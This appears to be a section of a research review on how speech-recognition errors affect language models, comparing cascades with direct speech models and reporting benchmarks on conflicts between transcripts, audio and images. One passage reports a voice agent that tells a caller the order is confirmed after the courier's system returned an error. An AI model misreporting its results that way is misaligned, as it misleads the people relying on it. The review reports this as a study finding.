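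In question answering, GPT-4o-mini did better than Llama-3.1-8B on accurate transcripts but worse on very noisy ones, so a comparison on clean text may not identify the best model for a noisy setting. Shapira and colleagues describe a similar reversal in summary scores, but they compared each model's summaries with its own summaries at other noise levels, so the reversal shows only that GPT-4o-mini's summaries deteriorated more steeply.

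To compare types of word, the team divided the relative improvement in the task score by the square root of the reduction in WER, then averaged the results over the noise levels. A high value means that correcting a few words improved the score a lot. The table shows the values for GPT-4o-mini.

| Words restored | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities (people, places, organisations) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
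| All nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Nouns | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| All remaining words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Adjectives | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Verbs | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Adverbs | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Named entities helped all four models most in question answering, although Llama-3.1 benefited more from nouns in general when summarizing. Verbs may matter less because the nouns around them often indicate what happened. On the labelling task, small words such as "what" and "do" were more useful to most of the models, presumably because they help distinguish a question from a statement.

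### Scoring a recogniser by the answers it changes

If a language model can repair some errors, a recogniser's WER includes mistakes that will never reach the user. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, propose the answer error rate (AER), which leaves these out. One language model writes as many questions as it can about the correct text. A second answers each question twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. A third judges whether the two answers have the same meaning. The AER is the share of questions whose answers differ, so a wrong word doesn't count if the second model repairs it and gives the same answer.

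The team also asked GPT-4o-mini to correct the transcripts directly. The table shows both tests on recordings of people reading sentences aloud.

| Recogniser | WER (%) | WER after correction (%) | AER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 14.8 | 12.3 | 24.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 20.5 | 11.6 | 23.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 17.8 | 10.2 | 23.0 |
| Whisper large | 5.6 | 6.0 | 14.8 |

Both versions of wav2vec 2.0 made more errors than the smallest Whisper, but had fewer left after correction. This is probably because wav2vec 2.0 spells words from their sound and has no built-in model of language, so its mistakes are often misspellings that a reader can decipher, while Whisper's are more often real words. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a test that included recognisers adapted to impaired speech. Whisper's transcripts were closest in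 meaning to the correct text, but their remaining errors seemed harder for a language model to correct.

Correction by a language model slightly increased the errors in the largest Whisper model's transcripts. Pulikodan and colleagues suspect that the language model also changed small grammatical flaws that were in the correct text. They attribute the errors that remain after correction largely to rare words, which recognisers of every size tend to get wrong and language models often fail to restore.

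The absolute values of AER are doubtful. On audiobook recordings, wav2vec 2.0 large had a WER of 2.8%, yet 26% of the answers differed. Some answers would probably differ even if the model received the correct text both times, but the team reports no test of this, so it is unclear how much of the 26% comes from the recogniser.

### The word, its context and the task

The Korean study and the comparison with typing left out numbers, which are central to *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026). The paper studies requests that a language model turns into a command for another program, such as "Set the temperature to 22". The researchers took 210 requests and made one small edit at a time to words with different roles, such as changing "the" to "a" or "22" to "32".

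The middle column of the table shows how much each kind of edit reduced the share of correct commands. The last column, based on real transcripts from three recognisers, shows how often a command failed when its transcript contained that kind of error. Those transcripts often contained several errors, so the failures can't all be attributed to that one.

| Word affected | Loss from a planted error (percentage points) | Failures after a real error (%) |
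|---|---|---|
| Negation ("not", "don't") | 25.7 | 48 |
| Number | 21.9 | 34 |
| Name | 17.1 | 29 |
| Word that determines the action | 12.4 | 26 |
| Other detail the command needs | 9.5 | 18 |
| Function word ("the", "of") | 2.9 | 9 |
| Other word the command doesn't need | 1.4 | 7 |

Even so, changing a number turned only 51 of the 210 commands from correct to wrong. That is surprisingly few, since the number should go straight into the command, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how the others stayed correct.

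A misrecognized word also does more damage when nothing else in the conversation repeats or constrains it. A phone number or an email address, for example, has almost no context to check it against. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that errors in customer service calls fell mainly on names, numbers and addresses, and that the system sometimes failed to recover even when callers spelled out their names. An outside source can supply the missing check. In the delivery example from Mishra and colleagues, the courier's system returns an error for the wrong tracking number. The model should then ask for the number again, but it tells the caller that everything is confirmed.

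Some tasks require the model to understand the prompt more exactly than others. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, spoken phrasing lowered scores by about 6 to 7 percentage points more than typing errors did on arithmetic and coding tasks. There was no clear difference on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the listed answers help the model work out what the question means.

Questions that require several searches might be especially vulnerable to recognition errors, because a wrong name in the first search can misdirect all the later ones. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) tested this with synthetic speech in four English accents. It compared a simple system that searched a collection of documents once with a more elaborate one that followed links between the people and places in the documents and wrote new searches as it went. On one set of questions, transcripts of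 the Nigerian-accented voice lowered F1 from 0.468 to 0.331 for the simple system and from 0.645 to 0.450 for the elaborate one. At least 87% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong involved mistranscribed names.

Bao concludes that elaborate searching amplifies recognition errors, because the elaborate system's score fell by 42% more than the simple one's. But the elaborate system also started with a higher score. As a share of its original score, it lost 30%, and the simple system lost 29%. On two other sets of questions, the elaborate system lost 19%, compared with 17% and 15% for the simple one. With faulty transcripts, the elaborate system still gave better answers than the simple one on all three sets.

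## Models that take in the sound directly

A speech language model works from the sound rather than a transcript, so transcription errors cannot carry into its output. Supporters of these models argue that transcription discards the sound itself and the recogniser's uncertainty about a word, both of which could be used to correct a mistake.

In an invented example, a caller asks a restaurant for a table for fifty, but the sound fits "fifteen" slightly better, by 55 to 45. The caller has already mentioned hiring the whole room, which makes a request for fifty people five times as likely as one for fifteen. A model that combines the sound with this context compares 0.55 × 1 with 0.45 × 5 and chooses "fifty", with a probability of 80%. In a cascade, the language model receives only the word "fifteen". If the recogniser gets such words right 97% of the time, the language model should compare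 0.97 × 1 with 0.03 × 5 and keep "fifteen", with a probability of 87%. A cascade loses information in this way whenever its recogniser passes on a close call as if it were certain.

A transcript adds no information about a recording that isn't already in the sound, so a model that used the sound perfectly would never do worse than a cascade. But real models may use the sound badly. For example, VoxStudio's pictures matched the spoken captions less well than a cascade's pictures did.

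### The same language model with and without a transcript

Billa tested whether speech language models behave differently from cascades when both use the same language model. For each open speech model, Billa built a cascade from Whisper large-v3 and the language model that the speech model uses: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. The two systems in a comparison usually contain different language models, which makes it hard to tell what causes a difference in their answers. For example, if Qwen2-Audio gives different answers from a cascade of Whisper and the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the cause could be its direct access to sound or its older language model.

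The systems sorted news stories by topic, judged whether film reviews were positive and answered common-sense questions. Synthetic voices read the material for these tasks aloud. The systems also had to recognise emotion and sarcasm in clips from television shows.

Two systems can have the same accuracy and still fail on different examples, so Billa measured how often they gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this agreement for chance:

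κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of identical answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two systems agree on 90% of yes-or-no questions and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8.

Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade at a κ of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on reviews. On common-sense questions, its agreement with a cascade that used a different language model was lower, at 0.65, so part of the apparent effect of removing the transcript came from the difference in language models.

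When both systems got a news topic wrong, they also chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Most of these errors came from faulty reasoning about correctly recognised words, but some came from mishearing. In a question about a mountie at a subway, both systems, including the one that used no transcript, misheard "mountie" as something like "Amante", missed the clue that the scene was in Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

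Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched cascade, with a κ of 0.85 on news topics and 0.54 on reviews. Billa concludes that the model processes speech differently from the cascade. But its language model may have changed during training on audio, in which case it would answer differently even when given a perfect transcript. Testing Qwen2-Audio on the written sentences would distinguish the two explanations.

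Taking in the sound directly brought no advantage. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio was right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. On emotion, Qwen2-Audio scored 43.6% and Ultravox 39.8%, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8% without access to tone of voice.

### Looking for a transcript inside the model

Billa also examined the layers inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A language model processes its input in a series of layers and normally produces words only from the last one. A technique called the logit lens applies the final word-producing step to earlier layers too, showing what text they would produce. Recognisable words appeared in the later layers of both models. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the resulting tokens appeared in the correct transcript, and the share in Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%. For a recording that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992",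 Ultravox's last layer produced "the House of Commons in July".

Billa then gave the text from Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of Llama. This copy agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox on news topics (κ = 0.94), because a few keywords reveal the topic. κ was only 0.14 on reviews and 0.25 on common-sense questions, so Ultravox must use more precise information for these tasks than the logit lens recovers.

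In another experiment, Billa erased the part of the internal signal from which a simple classifier could predict the words, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Erasing a random part of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points, so the models evidently need some text-like representation. But near-zero accuracy is suspiciously low, since a model that had lost only the speaker's words should still judge about half the reviews correctly by guessing. The erasure continued while the model was writing its answer, so it probably also damaged the model's ability to write.

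The cascade did better in background noise, even though access to the sound should have favoured the direct models. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. The direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on reviews and common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade on reviews to 5.6 points behind. Billa attributes the cascade's resilience to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. The comparison with Gemini does not control for the language model, because Google doesn't release Gemini's language model separately.

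### Household commands in background chatter

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. Semantic parsing means turning a request into a form a program can use, such as "action: decrease, object: heat". They compared the speech language model Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5. They trained both systems on the same written commands and correct outputs, without any recordings, and left Qwen2.5-Omni's speech encoder unchanged.

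The language models in the two systems are closely related but not identical. Given perfect text, their scores differed by about one point at most, so the difference between them cannot explain much of the gap on speech. The table shows the larger version of each system, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. The first and last rows give the percentage of commands that were right in every detail.

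| Test | Clean: direct | Clean: cascade | 5 dB: direct | 5 dB: cascade | 0 dB: direct | 0 dB: cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smart-home commands | 99.3 | 98.3 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Varied requests: type of request (% correct) | 86.0 | 82.0 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Varied requests: names, dates and other details (F1 × 100) | 65.1 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
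| Commands for the team's own product | 90.2 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

The direct model leads throughout, but its lead is small compared with how much noise worsens both systems' results. Its advantage on names, dates and other details also depends on model size. With the smaller models, the cascade is very slightly ahead on these details at 5 dB and below.

In several examples at 5 dB, the direct model, Qwen2.5-Omni, correctly interpreted speech that Whisper mistranscribed, as supporters of direct models hope. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade produced a command to deactivate an object called "feet", while Qwen2.5-Omni produced the correct command to decrease the heat. Whisper also transcribed "is it going to rain on monday" as "Is it going straight on Monday?". The cascade treated this as a question about transport, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised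 a question about the weather.

The reverse happened with "I would like to hear some rap music". Whisper transcribed it perfectly and the cascade produced a request for rap, but Qwen2.5-Omni produced the right kind of request with the wrong genre, rock. "Rap" and "rock" start with the same sound, and "rock music" is probably the more familiar phrase, so this error resembles the fluent substitutions that recognisers make. A misheard number could similarly lead to the right kind of command with the wrong amount.

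### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used Whisper large-v3 and mixed in voices from the same collection of recordings. They differ in almost everything else.

| | Billa | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct models | Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni in two sizes |
| Training for the task | None | Both systems, on written commands |
| Speech in the noise test | Synthetic voices | Recordings of people |
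| Required output | Mostly a choice between two and five answers | A command or its details |
| Points the cascade lost at 0 dB | 0.5 to 4.2 | 38 to 56 |

The last row suggests that Billa's noise test was much easier for the recogniser. News stories contain many words that indicate the topic, so a few errors do little harm, and clear synthetic voices may also stand out better from the background. A command like "Heat down" has only two words, so if Whisper gets one wrong, the language model has almost nothing from which to infer it. Access to the sound should help most in such cases.

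This explains why Billa's cascade lost so little, but not why the direct models lost more. The choice of model is probably part of the reason. Jung and Choi, who also worked on the semantic parsing study, used synthetic speech and whole questions in their Korean study, yet Qwen2.5-Omni still beat its cascade at every noise level. The voices and the length of the input therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-Omni may handle noise better than the four models Billa tested. Running it on Billa's tasks would show whether it does, but no such result appears to have been published.

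### Finding an object in a satellite image

In *From Sound to Sense*, Pang (2026) varied the quality of the recogniser instead. The system receives an aerial photograph and a spoken description, such as "The vehicle is on the upper left of the vehicle at the bottom", and must draw a box around the object described. The direct version turns the speech into vectors with Whisper's encoder and a small added network. The cascade transcribes the speech and processes the text with BERT, an older language model. Both versions use the same design for the part that finds the object.

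A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 units square and one is 3 units too far to the right, they share 70 square units and cover 130, so the ratio is 0.54 and the box counts as correct. At 4 units, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the box counts as wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on the same 500 descriptions.

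| Input | Correct boxes (%) |
|---|---|
| Transcript from the weak recogniser | 53.0 |
| Speech, basic direct model | 61.2 |
| Speech, best direct model | 72.0 |
| Transcript from the strong recogniser | 80.8 |
| Original text | 81.0 |

The weak recogniser often lost words that describe position. It turned the example above into "the vehicle is on the upper left of the vehicle on the vehicle". A model can still tell from this transcript that it should look for a vehicle, but not which one if the photograph contains several. If it picks the wrong vehicle, its box usually doesn't overlap the correct one, so losing one word can make a correct answer completely wrong.

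With the strong recogniser, the cascade got only one fewer description right than with the original text, and 44 more than the best direct model. That direct model started from the same trained speech component as the recogniser, so converting the component's output into words and processing those words worked better than passing on its vectors. This is probably because BERT had already learned from large amounts of written language, whereas the direct model had to learn how spoken descriptions relate to places in a picture from about 27,000 descriptions, each read in three versions.

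Training a direct model only on the final task can make it worse at distinguishing words. A simple classifier could identify the position word 64% of the time from the vectors of Whisper's unmodified encoder. After Pang trained the basic direct model to draw boxes, the accuracy from its vectors was 39%. The training rewarded the model only for putting the box in the right place, not for preserving words.

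The strong recogniser had unusually favourable conditions. Pang trained it on 80,973 synthetic recordings of descriptions like those in the test. The descriptions used a small vocabulary, and the same voice generator produced the training and test recordings. Real operators would speak less predictably. The best direct model's accuracy hardly changed when Pang tested it with unfamiliar voices and noises, but Pang reports no such test for the cascades.

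### Commercial voice models in 2026

Companies now sell direct models for telephone service, and several 2026 studies compare them with cascades. The studies rarely use matched language models, so they show which product works better but not exactly why.

The clearest evidence on misheard numbers comes from Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. They work for a freight technology company and tested agents that negotiate prices with truckers. OpenAI's direct model GPT-Live and two cascades, both using Deepgram's Nova-3 recogniser, received the same recorded lines in 77 calls each. GPT-Live's word error rate was 1.5%, compared with 4.9% and 6.0% for the cascades. It got 2.9% of the sums of money wrong, and the cascades got about 13% wrong.

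In one line, the trucker said in Spanish "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The transcript lacked "five hundred" in 20 of the 26 cascade calls. Among the replies that showed which amount the agent had understood, 11 of 12 from the cascades used 18,000, and all seven from GPT-Live used 18,500. The language model in the cascades had no basis for rejecting 18,000, since it was a normal price and the trucker had said it before the correction.

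All the lines came from one speaker with a good microphone, and Popoca Moran and colleagues attribute the result to this recogniser and its settings rather than to cascades in general. To check a price or record an agreement, GPT-Live still passes the task to a text model that reads a transcript. An error in that transcript could reach the contract even if GPT-Live's spoken reply was correct.

Results were more mixed in a wider comparison, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated caller made requests such as rebooking a flight. In clean audio, the best direct model completed 73.9% of the tasks and the best cascade 73.6%. A cascade with GPT-5.4 scored highest on a stricter measure that also required the agent to follow company policy and pronounce details correctly. When the caller had a French accent and spoke in a noisy coffee shop, the average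 completion rate fell by 19 percentage points for the seven cascades and by less than 5 for the three direct models.

Cascades that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. This does not prove that better transcription caused the difference, because there were only seven cascades and most used different language models. But a causal link is plausible, since a system can't look up a booking if it gets one character of the code wrong.

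Direct models also differ from one another. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves. Among the direct models, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks, Grok 43% and Ultravox 41%. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 45%. When speakers changed their minds mid-sentence, as in "to New York—actually, wait... make that Boston", GPT-Realtime succeeded 59% of the time and the cascade 18%. A faithful transcript would have included the correction, so either Whisper omitted it or GPT-4o failed to act on it, but the results don't show which.

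Models that work without a transcript still have trouble with names. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested direct models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on customer service tasks. The models completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks in clean audio and between 26% and 38% with noise, accents and interruptions, whereas GPT-5 completed 85% in writing. The direct models often got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then could not verify the caller's identity. Reviewers traced 26 of 91 failed conversations to misheard words and a larger number to faulty reasoning.

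Newer models may do much better. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported task success rates of 94.7% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, 91.5% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 74.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The tasks differ from those in τ-Voice, so the figures don't measure how much the models have improved.

### Choosing between the two

A cascade is the better choice when the vocabulary is limited and the developer can train a recogniser on it, as with Pang's satellite images. It also leaves a transcript, which makes errors easier to trace. The best current direct models do better with callers with varied accents in noisy places, although a poor direct model can do worse than an ordinary cascade. Direct input is also the only option for languages without a written form, and it makes a correct answer possible, though not certain, on tasks that depend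 on tone of voice.

Speed is only a modest reason to choose a direct model. Choi and colleagues measured 0.88 seconds per request for the larger direct model and 1.11 for its cascade. In the freight calls, GPT-Live's typical reply came after 2.4 seconds and the faster cascade's after 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

A developer who needs exact amounts or names should compare both kinds of system on recordings of the intended users and count errors in amounts and names separately from other errors.

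## Models given a transcript that contradicts the sound or the picture

Developers can give many models both a transcript and the sound, and a video model often receives subtitles along with the pictures and the soundtrack. If someone said "two dogs" and the transcript has "ten dogs", such a model has the evidence to correct the mistake, but it has to detect the disagreement and rely on the recording instead of the transcript.

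### Translating speech with a faulty transcript

Some speech translation models first write a transcript and then translate it, with the recording still in their input. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) tested in *Listening or Reading?* whether the recording protects the translation from errors in the transcript. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate English speech into six European languages, either from the transcript and the speech together or from the transcript alone, as in a cascade. Because the same model did both, any difference between the two must come from access to the speech.

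The team had Gemini 2.0 Flash replace 2.5% to 30% of the words in correct transcripts with a fluent but unrelated phrase. For example, "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". They scored the translations with xCOMET, a program that predicts how people would rate them.

As the share of replaced words grew, translation quality fell at almost the same rate with the recording as without it. The errors should have been easy to detect, since "sun shines" sounds nothing like "crust is" and makes the sentence absurd. The team estimated that the speech accounted for only about 2% of the input's contribution to the translation.

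A version trained with no transcript in three-quarters of the translation examples, which forced it to translate directly from speech, was slightly more robust. In another version, a quarter of the examples paired a corrupted transcript with the correct translation. Its translations hardly got worse even when 30% of the transcript's words were replaced, although the speech still contributed only about 5%. The original model had presumably learned to ignore the recording because its training transcripts were reliable.

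The second version had an advantage because the same procedure produced the errors in its training data and in the test. When it translated from its own transcripts, which contained only natural recognition errors, it scored 87.8 out of 100 with the speech and 87.5 without it. The gain is small, perhaps because there were few errors to correct.

### Descriptions written to contradict the sound

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions about recordings and supplied a written description with each recording. Qwen-Audio-Chat answered 87.8% of questions about everyday sounds correctly from the sound alone. It answered all of them correctly with a correct description, but only 1.7% with a false one, even though the instructions warned that the description might be inaccurate. Audio Flamingo 2 was affected least, but its accuracy still fell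 from 68.0% to 35.3%.

These figures are a poor guide to the damage from an ordinary misheard word. GPT-4o wrote each false description to contradict the correct answer. If the answer to "Are people speaking?" was yes, the description would be "There are no people speaking." A model that copies its answer from this text will be wrong nearly every time. A recognition error usually changes only a word or two, often in a part of the sentence that is irrelevant to the question. The questions were also about background sounds, coughs and emotions, not the words someone spoke.

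Training on 1,000 contradictory examples raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on everyday sounds paired with false descriptions from 1.5% to 42.1%. Its accuracy on coughs and other vocal sounds, which were not in the training examples, rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

### One changed word

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested errors closer to those of ordinary speech recognition. Billa took recordings of people reading sentences in eight languages and changed one element of each transcript, such as "his three daughters" to "his two daughters". This produced 57,602 conflicts between audio and transcript. The models had to choose between the two versions, for example by answering how many daughters there were. Billa told them that the transcript might be wrong and that they should answer from the audio.

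Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong transcript 16.6% of the time, GPT-4o 23.2%, Ultravox 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio 63.2%. The rates for changed numbers were similar, from 14.4% for Gemini to 63.3% for Qwen2-Audio. Even so, these models did better than a cascade, which would have had only the wrong transcript.

A model given only the recording would have done even better. The table shows how often each model answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of transcripts that can have the key word wrong before adding transcripts lowers overall accuracy.

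| Model | Sound only (%) | Sound and correct transcript (%) | Sound and wrong transcript (%) | Break-even share of wrong transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 98.6 | 76.8 | 27 |
| Ultravox | 82.2 | 86.8 | 51.2 | 13 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 6 |

A correct transcript raises Gemini's score by 0.6 points and a wrong one lowers it by 13.8, so transcripts lower its average score once more than about 4% of them are wrong (0.6 / (0.6 + 13.8)). Whisper large-v3 got the key word wrong in 6.7% of these recordings. At that rate, its transcripts would help GPT-4o and Ultravox but slightly harm Gemini and Qwen2-Audio. The estimate is rough, partly because the models received the warning about errors only when the transcript was wrong.

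When Billa replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript of it, so that both sources were text, and kept the same advice about which source to trust, Gemini followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. This comparison left out recordings in which Whisper got the key word wrong, and those were probably harder for the models too. But Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from sound alone, so errors in recognizing speech cannot explain most of the 16.6% of cases in which it followed the wrong text over the recording.

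The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the English and Japanese sentences, Gemini followed the wrong transcript 19.0% of the time with the standard warning, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told it was deliberately corrupted. The rate rose to 33.0% when Billa asked Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering. Gemini may have copied the supplied transcript instead of producing its own, but this prompt also left out the instruction to answer from the audio. Telling a model that every transcript is corrupt could keep it from benefiting from the correct ones.

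Some models can use a recording to correct real recognition errors. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to transcribe medical dictation with Whisper's transcript as a guide, and to trust the audio if the two clearly disagreed. Gemini corrected "see you soon" to "seizure", and the word error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.5%. Without the audio, its corrections brought no overall improvement, but the instructions for that test forbade adding or deleting words, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. GPT Audio, also given the audio and a transcript, raised the word error rate by more than eight percentage points on two of the three sets of recordings.

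### How written words win inside the model

A model might follow the text because the text overwrites the information it extracted from the sound, or because that information survives but has too little influence on the answer. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, tested these explanations in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using Billa's sentences read by a synthetic voice.

The researchers first looked for the components of each model that matter when it answers from text alone. They gave the model two versions of a sentence that differed in one fact, such as "closed stations" and "open stations", and estimated how much each component contributed to the difference between the answers. The highest-ranking components formed the "text circuit". They repeated the procedure with spoken sentences to find an "audio circuit".

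The team then gave the models contradictory text and speech and replaced one circuit's activity with its average value, which removes information about the particular sentence. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the speech.

| Model and type of fact | Both circuits intact | Text circuit disabled | Audio circuit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, adjectives | 33 | 82 | 13 |
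| Qwen2-Audio, numbers | 44 | 85 | 13 |
| Ultravox, adjectives | 37 | 92 | 4 |
| Ultravox, numbers | 18 | 95 | 0 |

With the text circuit disabled, the models usually gave the answer that matched the speech, so the text had not erased the speech information. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses this information, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. If the model adds up the evidence and gives text more weight, removing the text would also leave the speech to decide the answer.

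Input order mattered for one of the models. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the recording, but about half the time when it came first. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. A developer can easily test whether putting the transcript before the recording helps.

Cho and colleagues also tried to increase the influence of the sound without retraining. In both models, the internal representation of speech becomes more like that of text in the later layers. The team therefore ran each model once, copied the late representation of the speech, and inserted it into an earlier layer during a second run. The share of answers that matched the speech rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. Cho and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal because it means that the model favours neither source, but at that rate a user whose transcript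 is wrong would get an answer that matches the speech only half the time.

### Text, sound and pictures together

Adding pictures changes the result, and four benchmarks from 2026 disagree about which kind of input models favour.

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (OMD-Bench), Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) started with a video, a sound and a written passage about the same thing, such as a guitar. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else and asked a factual question, such as how many strings the instrument has. The 4,080 items cover 27 subjects, and each question has five options, including declining to answer. Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni, answered about 90% of questions correctly when everything matched. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average and replacing the video by 6.1, while replacing the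 sound had almost no effect.

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten models on 1,000 items, each combining a picture, a sound and a short sentence about three different things. The models had to choose which of the three the example was "mainly about". Eight models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each chose the text in 52% of cases. Every model chose the sound less than 21% of the time, and when there was no picture, all ten preferred text to sound.

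*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of the evidence. A picture could be a photograph of a dog or an image of a written sentence about a dog, and a sound could be a bark or a voice saying there was a dog. Each item also included a typed sentence, and the three inputs always disagreed. Five models answered open questions about 8,000 such items. The two forms of picture and two forms of sound made four pairings, or 20 combinations across the five models. In 18 of these, the model most often based its answer on the picture.

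Whether the models followed the sound or the picture depended heavily on the form of each. When the sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed a photograph 49.7% of the time but an image of a sentence only 12.7% of the time. When the picture was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed recorded noises 0.9% of the time and spoken statements 25.4% of the time. Tests that use noises such as barking and thunder may therefore underestimate how much weight models give to speech.

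*C³PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) contains about 3,400 items built from video, audio, images and text. Every item has a correct answer, unlike those in the two benchmarks where models usually favored the images. Some items require the model to combine information from several inputs, and others require it to reject a false one. People answered 88.6% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2% and Qwen3-Omni 44.0%. Between 86% and 95% of failures occurred because a model relied on one input and ignored the rest.

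Models did better when other evidence could settle the conflict. In one type of item, a video shows what caused an event while a confident voice gives a different cause. Ten models averaged 5.5% on these items. They averaged 61.6% on another type, in which a spoken disclaimer marks some of the evidence as unreliable and a still image helps settle the conflict. Elsewhere, the paper reports 33% and 92% for the same two types, which is also a large gap.

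The team also measured attention, an internal measure of which inputs a network draws on, and found that about 87% or more of it went to text in several models. The text in these items is mostly the question and formatting, so this does not show that the models would rely on a false transcript.

| Benchmark | Text supplied | What the model had to do | Favoured input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMD-Bench | A descriptive passage | Answer a factual question | Text |
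| *Beyond Text-Dominance* | A short sentence | Choose the main subject | Picture, in eight of ten models |
| Tri-PvP | A short sentence | Answer an open question | Picture, in 18 of 20 combinations |
| C³PO | Mostly just the question | Combine inputs or reject a false one | Depends on the item |

Newer models may rely more on pictures. The Gemini 3 models relied most on pictures in *Beyond Text-Dominance* and Tri-PvP. Text had the most influence in OMD-Bench, which did not include those models. But the design of the tests must also matter, because MiniCPM-o 2.6 relied most on text in OMD-Bench and most on pictures in the test by Yan and colleagues.

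The text in OMD-Bench is more detailed than a single short sentence, and Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased its influence. People recognised the subject equally well from the text, the video and the sound, but a model may still get more from a detailed passage. The question probably matters too, because a photograph can easily show what an example is "mainly about", whereas a question about guitar strings requires knowledge that models learned largely from text.

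### Recognising that the inputs disagree

When no input is clearly more reliable, a model should point out the conflict or decline to answer. In OMD-Bench, human judges declined about 98% of the questions for which all three inputs had been replaced, while models prompted to answer directly declined between about 14% and 81%. The models also declined too often when only two inputs were wrong. Gemini 2.0 declined 44% of those questions, although people could nearly always identify the right option.

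The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their errors. With two inputs replaced, Gemini 2.5 was right 70.5% of the time but assigned its answers an average probability of 98.5%. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them more confident. It also reduced how often Gemini 2.0 declined to answer when all its inputs were wrong, from 81% to 51%.

Models seem to detect contradictions more easily when all the evidence is in words. In Tri-PvP, when the picture contained a written sentence and the sound was a spoken one, Qwen2.5-Omni acknowledged the conflict or reported all three versions in 60.1% of cases, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 11.6% and Qwen3-Omni in 1.5%. With photographs or natural sounds, most models did so in less than 10% of cases.

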